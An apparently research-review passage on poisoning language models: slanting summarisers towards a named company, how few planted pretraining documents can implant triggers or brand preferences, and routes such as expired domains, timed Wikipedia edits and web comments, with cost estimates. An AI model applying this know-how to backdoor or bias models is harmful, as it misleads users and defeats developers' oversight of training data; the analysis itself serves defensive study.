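In all these tests the attacker trained the summariser, which Fendley and colleagues would class as model poisoning. The more relevant test for data poisoning is whether a slanted dataset can affect a model that somebody else trains.

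Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had their spun model summarise the XSum training articles with the trigger inserted. They discarded summaries that the judge didn't rate positive or that scored below 30 on ROUGE-1, then added the remaining 79,960 slanted pairs to the original 204,045. When a victim fine-tuned a clean BART on the mixture, the resulting model wrote positive summaries for 53.7 per cent of articles with the trigger, compared with 41.2 per cent for an unpoisoned model. This 12.5-point gain is about half of what direct spinning achieved. ROUGE-1 fell by 1.1 points.

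The planted pairs made up 28 per cent of the examples and all contained the same name, so a victim who counted the names in the dataset would have found them. The paper reports no results for a lower poison rate, so it doesn't show how many pairs an attacker would need.

The researchers also tested whether the slant survives when a victim trains a tampered model further. In one test, they trained the slant into BART during pretraining, using different news articles from the victim's, and then fine-tuned the model on clean XSum data. Positive summaries rose by 6.4 points when the trigger was present, and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6 points. In the other test, they trained an already slanted summariser on clean XSum data for 50,000 more steps, which reduced the rise in positive summaries from 24.1 points to 3.6.

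Clean training therefore removed most of the slant but not all of it. Longer training weakened the slant even when the attacker controlled the training. The spun model wrote positive summaries for 65 per cent of articles with the trigger after 200,000 steps, but for only 49 per cent after 300,000. Its ROUGE scores also improved, so the extra training seems to have favoured accuracy over spin. This is mildly encouraging for a newsroom that downloads a summariser, since fine-tuning it on a trustworthy archive should reduce this kind of slant.

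### Later attacks on summarisers

Most later work on summarisers does not target a chosen name. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) tried to make models reverse the sentiment of whatever they summarised. They fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus on 2,000 examples each from a news dataset and a scientific one. They chose which examples to alter using influence functions, which estimate how strongly a single training example affects a model's output. They then used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the summaries in those examples with the opposite sentiment.

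In one example from Thota and Nilizadeh's appendix, the original summary describes a disappointing US jobs report and quotes a blog's reaction, "Bad number". The poisoned version changes the quote to "Good number". This falsifies the reaction rather than slanting it, and anyone who compared the summary with the article would catch it.

Altering 5 per cent of the examples had a slight effect, and altering 30 per cent skewed all three models heavily. Much of the change came between 10 and 20 per cent. When the researchers used BART to select the examples and then trained T5 on the poisoned news dataset, T5 inverted 23.5 per cent of its summaries at the lower rate and 80.4 per cent at the higher. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the victim will use. But these poisoning rates are far above the 0.1 per cent that Yan and colleagues needed to slant Alpaca's answers about Joe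 Biden.

As a side effect, poisoning led the models to copy sentences from the articles instead of writing their own, for reasons that are unclear. BART began to do this once 7.5 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and the other two models did so at 10 per cent.

In the most recent test, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) poisoned nine summarisers, including newer models such as Llama-3-8B, Qwen-3 and Mistral-7B, and added two subtler attacks. In one, GPT-5-mini changed a single fact in each planted summary and kept the rest of the wording. In the other, it changed how a summary portrayed a demographic group, for instance by giving men more of the leading roles. All nine models again shifted towards copying, so this side effect isn't limited to old architectures.

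The 2026 paper is mainly about defence, and its results suggest why spin would be harder to detect than inversion. Its method ranks training examples by influence and searches the top fifth, which for Llama-3-8B contained 83 per cent of the pairs with inverted sentiment. A negative summary of a positive article contradicts everything else the model has learned and forces large changes to its weights, while an accurate but flattering summary would probably force smaller ones. The paper's sentiment check also flags only complete reversals between positive and negative, so a summary that turned bad news about Tarrow into neutral news would pass.

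A third line of work still centres on a chosen name but studies answers instead of summaries. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of its fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-2-7B to be positive or negative about Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion, and had GPT-5-nano score the negativity of its answers from 0 to 1. The unaltered model scored 0.13 on all three topics. Attacks meant to plant criticism of Biden raised this to as much as 0.61. Attacks meant to plant praise lowered it only to 0.10 at best on any topic, because the model was already so positive.

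This limit probably doesn't apply to news. Reporters write a lot about accidents, lawsuits and losses, and the judge rated most of BART's ordinary summaries of BBC stories negative. A summariser that favours a company could therefore soften many of them.

### How far the BART results carry over

BART-base is tiny by current standards. The models in *PoisonForge* have between 14 and 230 times as many parameters, and even those are small enough for a university group to fine-tune. BART also learned to summarise from hundreds of thousands of article-summary pairs. A current chat model learns to summarise through pretraining, instruction tuning and comparisons of its answers, so no single dataset influences its summaries as much.

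We can't use the BART experiments to predict how large a slant an attacker could plant in a current system, how many examples it would take, or whether the slant would survive the developer's later training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried BART-large, which has about three times as many parameters, and the gain in positive summaries was 19.8 points, somewhat less than for the smaller model. They expected newer and bigger models to give the attacker better results, but one comparison within one model family is weak evidence for or against that.

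The limits of ROUGE do carry over, and so does the room for spin, which comes from the task and not the model. The experiments also show that a training signal can make a model's summaries more flattering only when a chosen name appears, with little loss of measured quality.

Producing slanted summaries has become much easier since 2021. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed the four-part loss because nobody could easily produce them then. Now an attacker can ask a chat model for accurate summaries that are favourable to Tarrow and add them to a dataset, with no access to the victim's training. Draganov and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's sentiment towards a name through fine-tuning, so it would be surprising if summaries could not be slanted the same way.

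Summaries may still be harder to slant than open-ended answers. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied their method to GPT-2, which continued a text freely, the share of positive outputs rose by 46 percentage points, from 48.3 to 94.4 per cent. For summaries on XSum, the gain was 24 points. GPT-2 could insert the word "fantastic" anywhere, whereas a summariser has to convey what the article reports.

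None of these studies fine-tuned a current model on accurate but flattering summaries of one company and then compared how it treated that company and its competitors. The experiment wouldn't be expensive, since it would need only a few hundred articles about each company, a judge that took no part in the training, and ratings of the sentiment towards the company rather than the overall tone of the summary.

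## How much poisoned text it takes to plant a preference in pretraining

The attackers in these experiments supplied fine-tuning examples or trained the model themselves. Someone who can only publish web pages has to poison the pretraining data, where their text is mixed with trillions of other tokens. If the attack requires a fixed share of the corpus, it gets more expensive as corpora grow, but a small company could afford it if the number of pages required stays the same.

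### Making a model prefer one company to its rival

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poison planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

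One of their four attacks, belief manipulation, has no trigger and aims to make the model prefer one named thing to another for every user who asks. The researchers drew up 50 pairs of competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, and picked the favourite in each pair at random. Another 50 pairs concerned facts, and the favourite was the wrong answer (for instance, that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest). For each pair, they had GPT-4o write 50 questions with answers. They put 40 into the corpus as short dialogues and kept the other 10 for testing. In one of these dialogues, a user might ask whether Citroen or Renault has better roadside assistance, and the assistant names Citroen.

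The attack counts as successful on a test question if

p(Citroen is better than Renault) > p(Renault is better than Citroen)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. After fine-tuning and DPO, the poisoned models still leaned towards the planted favourites, for products as well as facts. The paper shows the size of the shift only in a chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the net gain was a quarter of the comparisons at most.

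At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the researchers had a large amount of poisoned text to work with, 100 million tokens in all, or about a million for each pair. If a dialogue was 50 tokens long, each of the 40 dialogues for a pair would have appeared about 500 times. They didn't test belief manipulation at a lower rate.

Their other three attacks used triggers, and the results differed widely:

| Attack | Planted behaviour | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
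|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish in up to 100 per cent of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreaking | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Preferring one named thing to another | A consistent shift of 25 points at most |

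Jailbreaking failed because the models never learned it properly, even before safety training. Gibberish was much easier to plant, and it survived later training even when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned. The amount of text an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour, and a result for gibberish is a poor guide to how much is needed to plant a preference.

### The 250-document result

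Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the absolute amount of poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, varied both. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus.

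Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as the words in a text become less probable. Text was already visibly broken at an increase of 50.

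The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The pattern also held for a less destructive behaviour. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. For fine-tuning, they fitted a formula to their results on Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present:

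success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples to succeed half the time in a dataset of 1,000, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, but the number of poisoned examples needed clearly depends only weakly on n.

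### Why a fixed count matters more than a percentage

If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the corpus, an attacker would need more documents for a larger corpus. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1 per cent of the corpus is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. For a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, like that of Olmo 3, it is about 3.6 million documents. If 250 documents are enough in both cases, collecting more text does not protect the developer. A larger crawl even helps the attacker, because it includes more of the places where they can publish.

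In its account of the study, Anthropic says that creating 250 documents is trivial compared with creating millions. It also argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any chosen text into the corpus, not the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

A percentage still matters for the general quality of a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models on larger doses of poison and measured the damage on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

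Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They didn't measure any planted behaviour. But if the two findings hold together, a growing corpus suits the attacker, because 250 documents become a smaller share of it and do less of the general damage that might give them away.

A fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for the gibberish attack, however much clean text the model trains on, because no clean document contains the trigger or shows what normally follows it. The researchers suspect that the attack's success depends on how many training steps include some poison, which would explain why they needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same step.

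### When honest text mentions the same name

A company's name, unlike the made-up trigger, appears in text that the attacker didn't write. Suppose a corpus contains h honest documents about a name and an attacker adds p planted ones. The planted share of everything the model reads about that name is

p / (p + h)

For a made-up trigger, h is zero, so the share is 100 per cent in a corpus of any size. The following illustrative figures assume that each document contains one mention, and that all planted documents and 40 per cent of honest documents are favourable.

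| | Tarrow Ferries | A well-known politician |
|---|---|---|
| Honest documents | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Planted documents | 250 | 250 |
| Planted share | 4.8 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| Favourable share after planting | 42.9 per cent | 40.003 per cent |
| Planted documents needed for a 4.8 per cent share | 250 | 250,000 |

On this argument, the percentage of planted text does matter, but it should be measured against the text about the name rather than the whole corpus. If the developer's next crawl collected 10,000 unpoisoned documents about Tarrow, the same 250 planted ones would make up only 2.4 per cent of the documents about it.

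However, a planted page probably competes mainly with text about the same question, rather than with every document that mentions its subject. Millions of pages may mention the politician while hardly any discuss whether she kept a promise to one shipyard, so a narrow claim about a famous person could face as little competing text as general praise of an unknown firm.

Fine-tuning offers some support for the argument, since Yan and colleagues weakened a planted slant against Joe Biden by adding neutral examples about him. Clean examples that leave the name out can have the opposite effect. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a kind of bird and receives an obsolete name from an 1838 book. On their own, these examples made the models adopt a 19th-century persona in at most 10 per cent of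 their answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice receives a bird name still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent in Qwen3-8B, and the persona rarely appeared for anyone else.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that training only on the poison leaves it unclear whether the old-fashioned manner belongs to birds or to Michael. The clean examples rule out birds. If something similar happens in pretraining, honest articles about other ferry companies could tie planted praise more firmly to Tarrow's name, while honest articles about Tarrow would still count against that praise. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, since with 100 instead of 600 the persona appeared in only 7.7 per cent of another model's answers.

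A model can be poisoned even after it has read plenty of honest text. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued the pretraining of models on text containing false statements. The models' factual beliefs shifted, and the new beliefs persisted across prompt formats and, more weakly, in other languages. *Layer of Truth* tested facts rather than opinions, and the poison came after ordinary pretraining, but the result is still a reason not to assume that earlier honest text will protect a name from a planted preference.

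### A test on Boeing, Pfizer and Citroen

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of how the amount of poisoned text affects a model's opinions in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study of poison in web comments. They tried to make models prefer Citroen to Renault, Boeing to Airbus and Pfizer to Moderna, with a separate training run for each pair. For each run, they repeated 40 short dialogues until these made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

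Clean models chose the attacker's favourite in roughly half of the test comparisons. At the lowest poison rate, the rise above that baseline grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which seems odd until one works out how much poison each model read. Here is a selection of the results, sorted by that amount:

| Planted tokens | Parameters | All training tokens | Rise before fine-tuning (points) | Rise after fine-tuning (points) |
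|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 18.7 | 3.3 |
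| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the shift tracks the amount of planted text much more closely than its share of the training data, and levels off near 19 points. With 260,000 to 284,000 planted tokens, the 65-million and 709-million-parameter models moved by similar amounts, although the larger one was trained on 11 times as much text, which presumably included about 11 times as many unpoisoned mentions of Boeing. So something like the fixed count seems to apply to opinions about famous companies, at least in small models.

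Clean text may still have diluted the poison somewhat. About 600,000 planted tokens moved a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, but 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2. The larger models in this experiment were also trained on larger corpora, so their quicker learning could have offset part of the dilution.

The number of documents is a misleading unit here because documents vary in length. The gibberish attack's 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is within the range that moved these preferences by roughly 10 to 16 points. Matching that total with 50-token comments would take about 8,400 of them. The preference shift is also a far weaker effect than reliable gibberish, and the test questions closely resembled the planted ones. A shift in such comparisons doesn't show that the model would write a kinder summary of a Boeing accident.

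### What remains after later training

Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the preference. In the two largest models, only 0.9 to 3.3 points remained across all doses. Each score comes from 20 test questions per pair of companies, so differences this small are hard to tell from noise. When Graf and colleagues dropped labels such as "Q:" and made the planted text look more like ordinary comments, the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed a shift of 18.2 points before fine-tuning and none afterwards.

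This is hard to reconcile with the belief manipulation experiment, in which preferences survived both fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Too little poison can't explain the difference, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on up to 52 million planted tokens about a single pair, some 50 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used. The two teams fine-tuned on different conversations, which may explain it, but nobody has tested this.

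Other planted behaviours have survived better. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a rule that made AI agents issue a harmful command when they encountered a file path containing a certain company's name. The behaviour survived fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), and it was stronger in larger models. Perhaps this is because fine-tuning teaches a chatbot to compare any two products more evenly but doesn't discourage it from responding to an unusual path. The study trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so it provides little evidence about the fixed count.

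The German backdoor was more fragile. It faded slowly when the researchers continued pretraining on clean text. When they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer would have to know about the behaviour to do that.

Later training can also change a preference between companies without mentioning them. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tracked brand choices through three open training pipelines. Fine-tuning mostly left the choices alone, but DPO moved them by 11 to 24 points towards the brands that most chatbots recommend, such as Brooks over Nike for running shoes, even though the DPO data contained almost no brand comparisons. DPO could therefore override or strengthen a planted preference, but Graf and colleagues stopped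 before that stage. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on clean data can also revive a planted behaviour that had almost vanished, appearing in at most 0.2 per cent of cases beforehand.

### The objection that laboratory models are small

The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the pretraining mix of Olmo 3, a full-scale model, is about 23 times that size. The trend in the study held over a 20-fold increase in clean text, but it could break down over another increase at least as large.

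The researchers reply that larger models learn from fewer examples, which should offset the extra clean text. They also say their results fit the trend Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning, and they expect larger models to be easier to poison. Anthropic is more cautious and says it "remains unclear how far this trend will hold", or whether it applies to more complex behaviours. That caution seems especially right for opinions, because the largest model in the Boeing experiment was trained on only 52 billion tokens, and a commercial corpus would contain far more honest text about the company.

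A similar objection applies to Zhang and colleagues, who trained on only about 5 per cent of the full corpus behind the models they copied. They consider their models reasonable approximations despite the loss of ability. That is generous, because their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 per cent on eight benchmarks, against 63 per cent for the fully trained original. Their better reply is that they trained from scratch, whereas earlier studies only imitated pretraining poison by fine-tuning finished models. They also suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones survive. A developer could do the same with a harmless preference between two invented companies, and vary the number of neutral documents about each to measure how much competing text protects a name.

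## How planted text reaches a training corpus

In all these pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves. An outside attacker has to publish text somewhere and hope that a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. If only one planted page in a thousand reaches the corpus, an attack that needs 250 documents requires publishing 250,000 pages.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how an attacker could alter training data, because most earlier work had assumed that the attacker could. They found two weaknesses in how maintainers distribute large datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose owners can change, and others are copies of Wikipedia made at predictable times.

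### Web addresses that change hands

A collection of several hundred million images is expensive to store and raises copyright and privacy problems, so its maintainers often publish only a list that pairs each image's web address with a caption. People who use the dataset download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and serve a different picture from the old address, although they can't change the caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

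"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a 2022 check for expired domains that were for sale in ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For $1,000, the share would have been at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M and 0.10 per cent of COYO-700M. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains, with 6.48 per cent in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71 per cent in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. COYO-700M already contained expired domains on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

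The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests those domains received, returning only an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for domains that had changed both owner and content since a dataset's release, and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. The closest match was a domain speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request.

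Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks, as did three more released after they first posted their findings.

Expired domains threaten a news summariser less than these prices suggest. Most of the datasets pair images with captions, but text corpora rely heavily on Common Crawl, which archives the pages themselves. If someone bought the lapsed domain of a shipping magazine today, the articles that Common Crawl stored in 2021 would not change. The buyer could only publish new pages there and wait for a later crawl.

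### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site, so developers use snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a regular schedule. If an article about Tarrow contains a false sentence when a snapshot is taken, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer corrects the article ten minutes later.

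In 2022 the foundation made snapshots of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each took nearly a day. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. From one snapshot, Carlini and colleagues could therefore estimate when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An edit made too late would miss the snapshot, and one made too early would give volunteers time to undo it. The expected share of successful edits is

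share = average over all articles of (1 − r) × m

where r is the probability that a volunteer undoes the edit before the snapshot reaches the article, and m is 1 if the edit arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. With the best choice of timing, the share was 6.5 per cent.

This number is the success rate for single attempts, not the portion of Wikipedia that an attacker could corrupt. It is cautious in one respect, because the researchers assumed the less favourable case whenever they were unsure when the software had copied an article. But it does not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive users, and the researchers say that poisoning that much of Wikipedia is unlikely ever to happen. They made no edits themselves and used 18 months of public edit records to estimate how quickly volunteers respond.

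The same calculation for 35 other languages gave success rates from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. In 22 of the languages the attack was easier than in English, mainly because a smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Multilingual datasets also tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an engineering record, reports that the foundation dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026 and began publishing files from a new export process alongside the old ones. Attackers now have 12 snapshots a year to target instead of 24. The timings from 2022 don't describe the new process, but the foundation has no plan to retire the old system's file of articles, so the snapshots may still be partly predictable.

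Wikipedia also makes up a much smaller share of modern corpora than of earlier ones. It supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but *Olmo 3* reports that Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04 per cent of training tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, though Olmo 3's developers did not do so in the pretraining mix. The Wikipedia text in that mix came from March 2023, more than two years before the model's release. An attacker who gets text into one snapshot therefore can't count on a developer using that snapshot.

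### Edits that stay because they are accurate

The timing of an edit doesn't matter if no volunteer has a reason to undo it. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that adds sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as supermarkets, restaurant chains and politicians. The group had made 125 edits to 115 pages, following Wikipedia's rules. One of the three researchers belongs to the group, and the paper recommends this kind of editing to other campaigners.

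In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They then estimated how strongly each passage influenced the model's predictions on 80 questions about animal welfare. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages all came from the edits. On 90 questions about other subjects, such as how many stores a supermarket has, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, as expected by chance. The influential edits tended to contain specific, dated facts, such as a restaurant chain's promise to phase out battery-cage eggs and a charity's complaint about the chain's slow progress.

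The result is less impressive than it sounds because the random passages had nothing to do with animal welfare, so almost any text on the subject would have beaten them. The edits also made up half of the training passages, a share they could never have in a real corpus. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the model's predictions, not what a chatbot tells its users.

Still, the campaign shows how a slant could enter a corpus without any falsehood. A sourced paragraph about the injured crew or Tarrow's safety awards could stay in the article for years and appear in every snapshot. A volunteer checking it for accuracy would leave it in place.

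### Comments on other people's pages

Most training text comes from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors post comments. An attacker can't know which of these pages a developer will keep. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that a comment planted on a random crawled page would end up in the corpus:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

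The first term is the probability that the attacker can add text to the page. The second is the probability that the text survives when software strips the page down to its main content, and the third is the probability that the page then passes the developer's filters.

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. When they ran the extraction program used for Olmo 3 on these pages, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments remained in the output.

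The third term combines several filters from the same pipeline. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. Of those, 40.4 per cent passed the checks for English, and 47.1 per cent of the remainder passed a quality classifier, so 5.5 per cent of the pages passed every filter. Pages with their original comments passed slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent, but Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant.

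The whole calculation is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent of crawled pages. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, though, and an attacker could skip them. Among pages that do, the chance of inclusion is about 4 per cent, so some 6,300 successful posts would be enough.

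The first term is probably too high because it counts pages on which comments appear, and many sites require an account to post. In the paper's breakdown of comment platforms, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages, or 23 per cent, accepted comments without one. If the attacker used only those pages, the overall estimate would fall to about 0.03 per cent. Some sites also block automated posts in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't show.

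### Is the comment route bigger than Wikipedia?

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 per cent figure for comments with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the collection of text used to train Olmo 3, which is 0.067 per cent of documents. They conclude that planted comments could affect more of the corpus than all of Wikipedia makes up. But the two percentages have different denominators, because the comment figure is a share of the pages a crawler collects, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents that remain after processing.

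The numbers in *Olmo 3* allow a rough correction. Its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. If 0.13 per cent of those were comment pages, there would be about 330 million. Removing duplicates cut the filtered web pages by three-quarters. If comment pages shrank by the same proportion, about 80 million would be left, 12 times the 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

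That supports the conclusion, at least when one counts documents. The two amounts are nearly equal when one counts text, because a planted comment is only a small part of its page. At about 50 tokens each, 80 million comments contain 4 billion tokens, compared with 3.7 billion in the Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents. To reach that total, an attacker would also have to comment on all of the more than 8 billion pages with comments in the original crawl. Like the 6.5 per cent for Wikipedia, the estimate describes how much of the corpus is exposed, not how much anyone could realistically poison.

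### Why advertisements don't get in

An advertiser can pay to place text on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising units in Common Crawl's archive. They tested programmatic advertising, in which an automated auction chooses an advertisement each time someone opens a page. The page itself contains only an empty slot and a script that runs the auction. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts, so it stores the empty slot.

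Some crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the ad slots then filled, but 75.9 per cent of the units were separate documents embedded in the page, and the browser hides their contents from the surrounding page. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. Two-thirds of that text was topic links that Google displays when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray code.

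These results don't cover sponsored articles, which the researchers left out because the site's owner approves each one. A paid feature about Tarrow's new ferries is part of the page's main text, so a crawler would read it like any other article.

### Why opinions survive rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

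| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one thing is better than another | The claim | 65.3 per cent |
| Harmful answer with a trigger | The answer | 70.0 per cent |
| Harmful answer with a trigger | The trigger | 6.7 per cent |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Both parts | 1.2 per cent |
| Repeated question after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0 per cent |

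Rewriting text with a model offers much less protection against planted opinions than against the gibberish attack, because a paraphrase is supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning. A string of random characters has no meaning to keep, so the rewriting model drops it or turns it into something else. But if the text says that Citroen is more comfortable than Renault, a faithful paraphrase will keep the claim.

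It may still weaken them indirectly. The question-and-answer format survived in only 34.3 per cent of the pages, about half as often as the claim itself. In the researchers' training test, this format somewhat affected how much of the preference lasted.

### What a fading preference does to the threat

In that test, on brands such as Boeing and Citroen, instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference from the larger models. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, tuning removed all of the preference from the largest model but left an effect of 9.0 points in the smallest, about half of the original shift. So a preference can last without labels, and model size seems to matter more than labels do.

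Together, the two halves of the study suggest that the attack would take a lot of effort. In these small models, shifting the preference by roughly 10 to 16 points took about as much text as 8,400 short comments. If each comment had a 4 per cent chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to post more than 200,000 to get that many into the corpus. Most of the resulting preference would then disappear when the developer turned the model into a chatbot.

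Attackers also face a trade-off between planting gibberish and planting an opinion. Gibberish planted in pretraining survives later training well but almost never survives rewriting of the text, while a planted opinion usually survives rewriting but fades in later training. A developer who rewrites the text and trains the model further would block much of each attack, even without intending to.

This evidence doesn't rule out the route, since planted preferences survived later training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Graf and colleagues' instruction tuning used general conversations and safety examples. A bank that builds a sentiment classifier directly on a pretrained model would use neither, and its narrower training might remove less of the preference. A model that compares two companies evenly might also describe one more favorably in a summary.

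Graf and colleagues also suggest that attackers could more easily saturate the web in languages with less text online, and the same may be true of text about an obscure company. For well-known brands in English, though, their results suggest that comments are a poor way to change what a chatbot recommends.

### One pipeline and no live test

The inclusion estimate depends on a single set of filters, and commercial developers don't publish theirs. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected text from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed AI crawlers fluent writing with deliberate errors, and ran it through three public filtering pipelines. DCLM kept 0.1 per cent of the text, FineWeb 13.0 per cent and C4 50.8 per cent, and none of them removed text because of its errors.

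Part of this spread reflects how strict each pipeline is overall. DCLM kept 0.2 per cent of a sample of ordinary crawled pages, FineWeb 8.7 per cent and C4 15.3 per cent. A strict pipeline discards honest and planted pages alike, so it may not reduce the planted share of the corpus much. It does reduce the number of planted pages, which is what matters if an attack needs a fixed amount of text. Because pipelines differ so much, the estimate of 5.5 per cent for comment pages could be far too high or too low for another developer.

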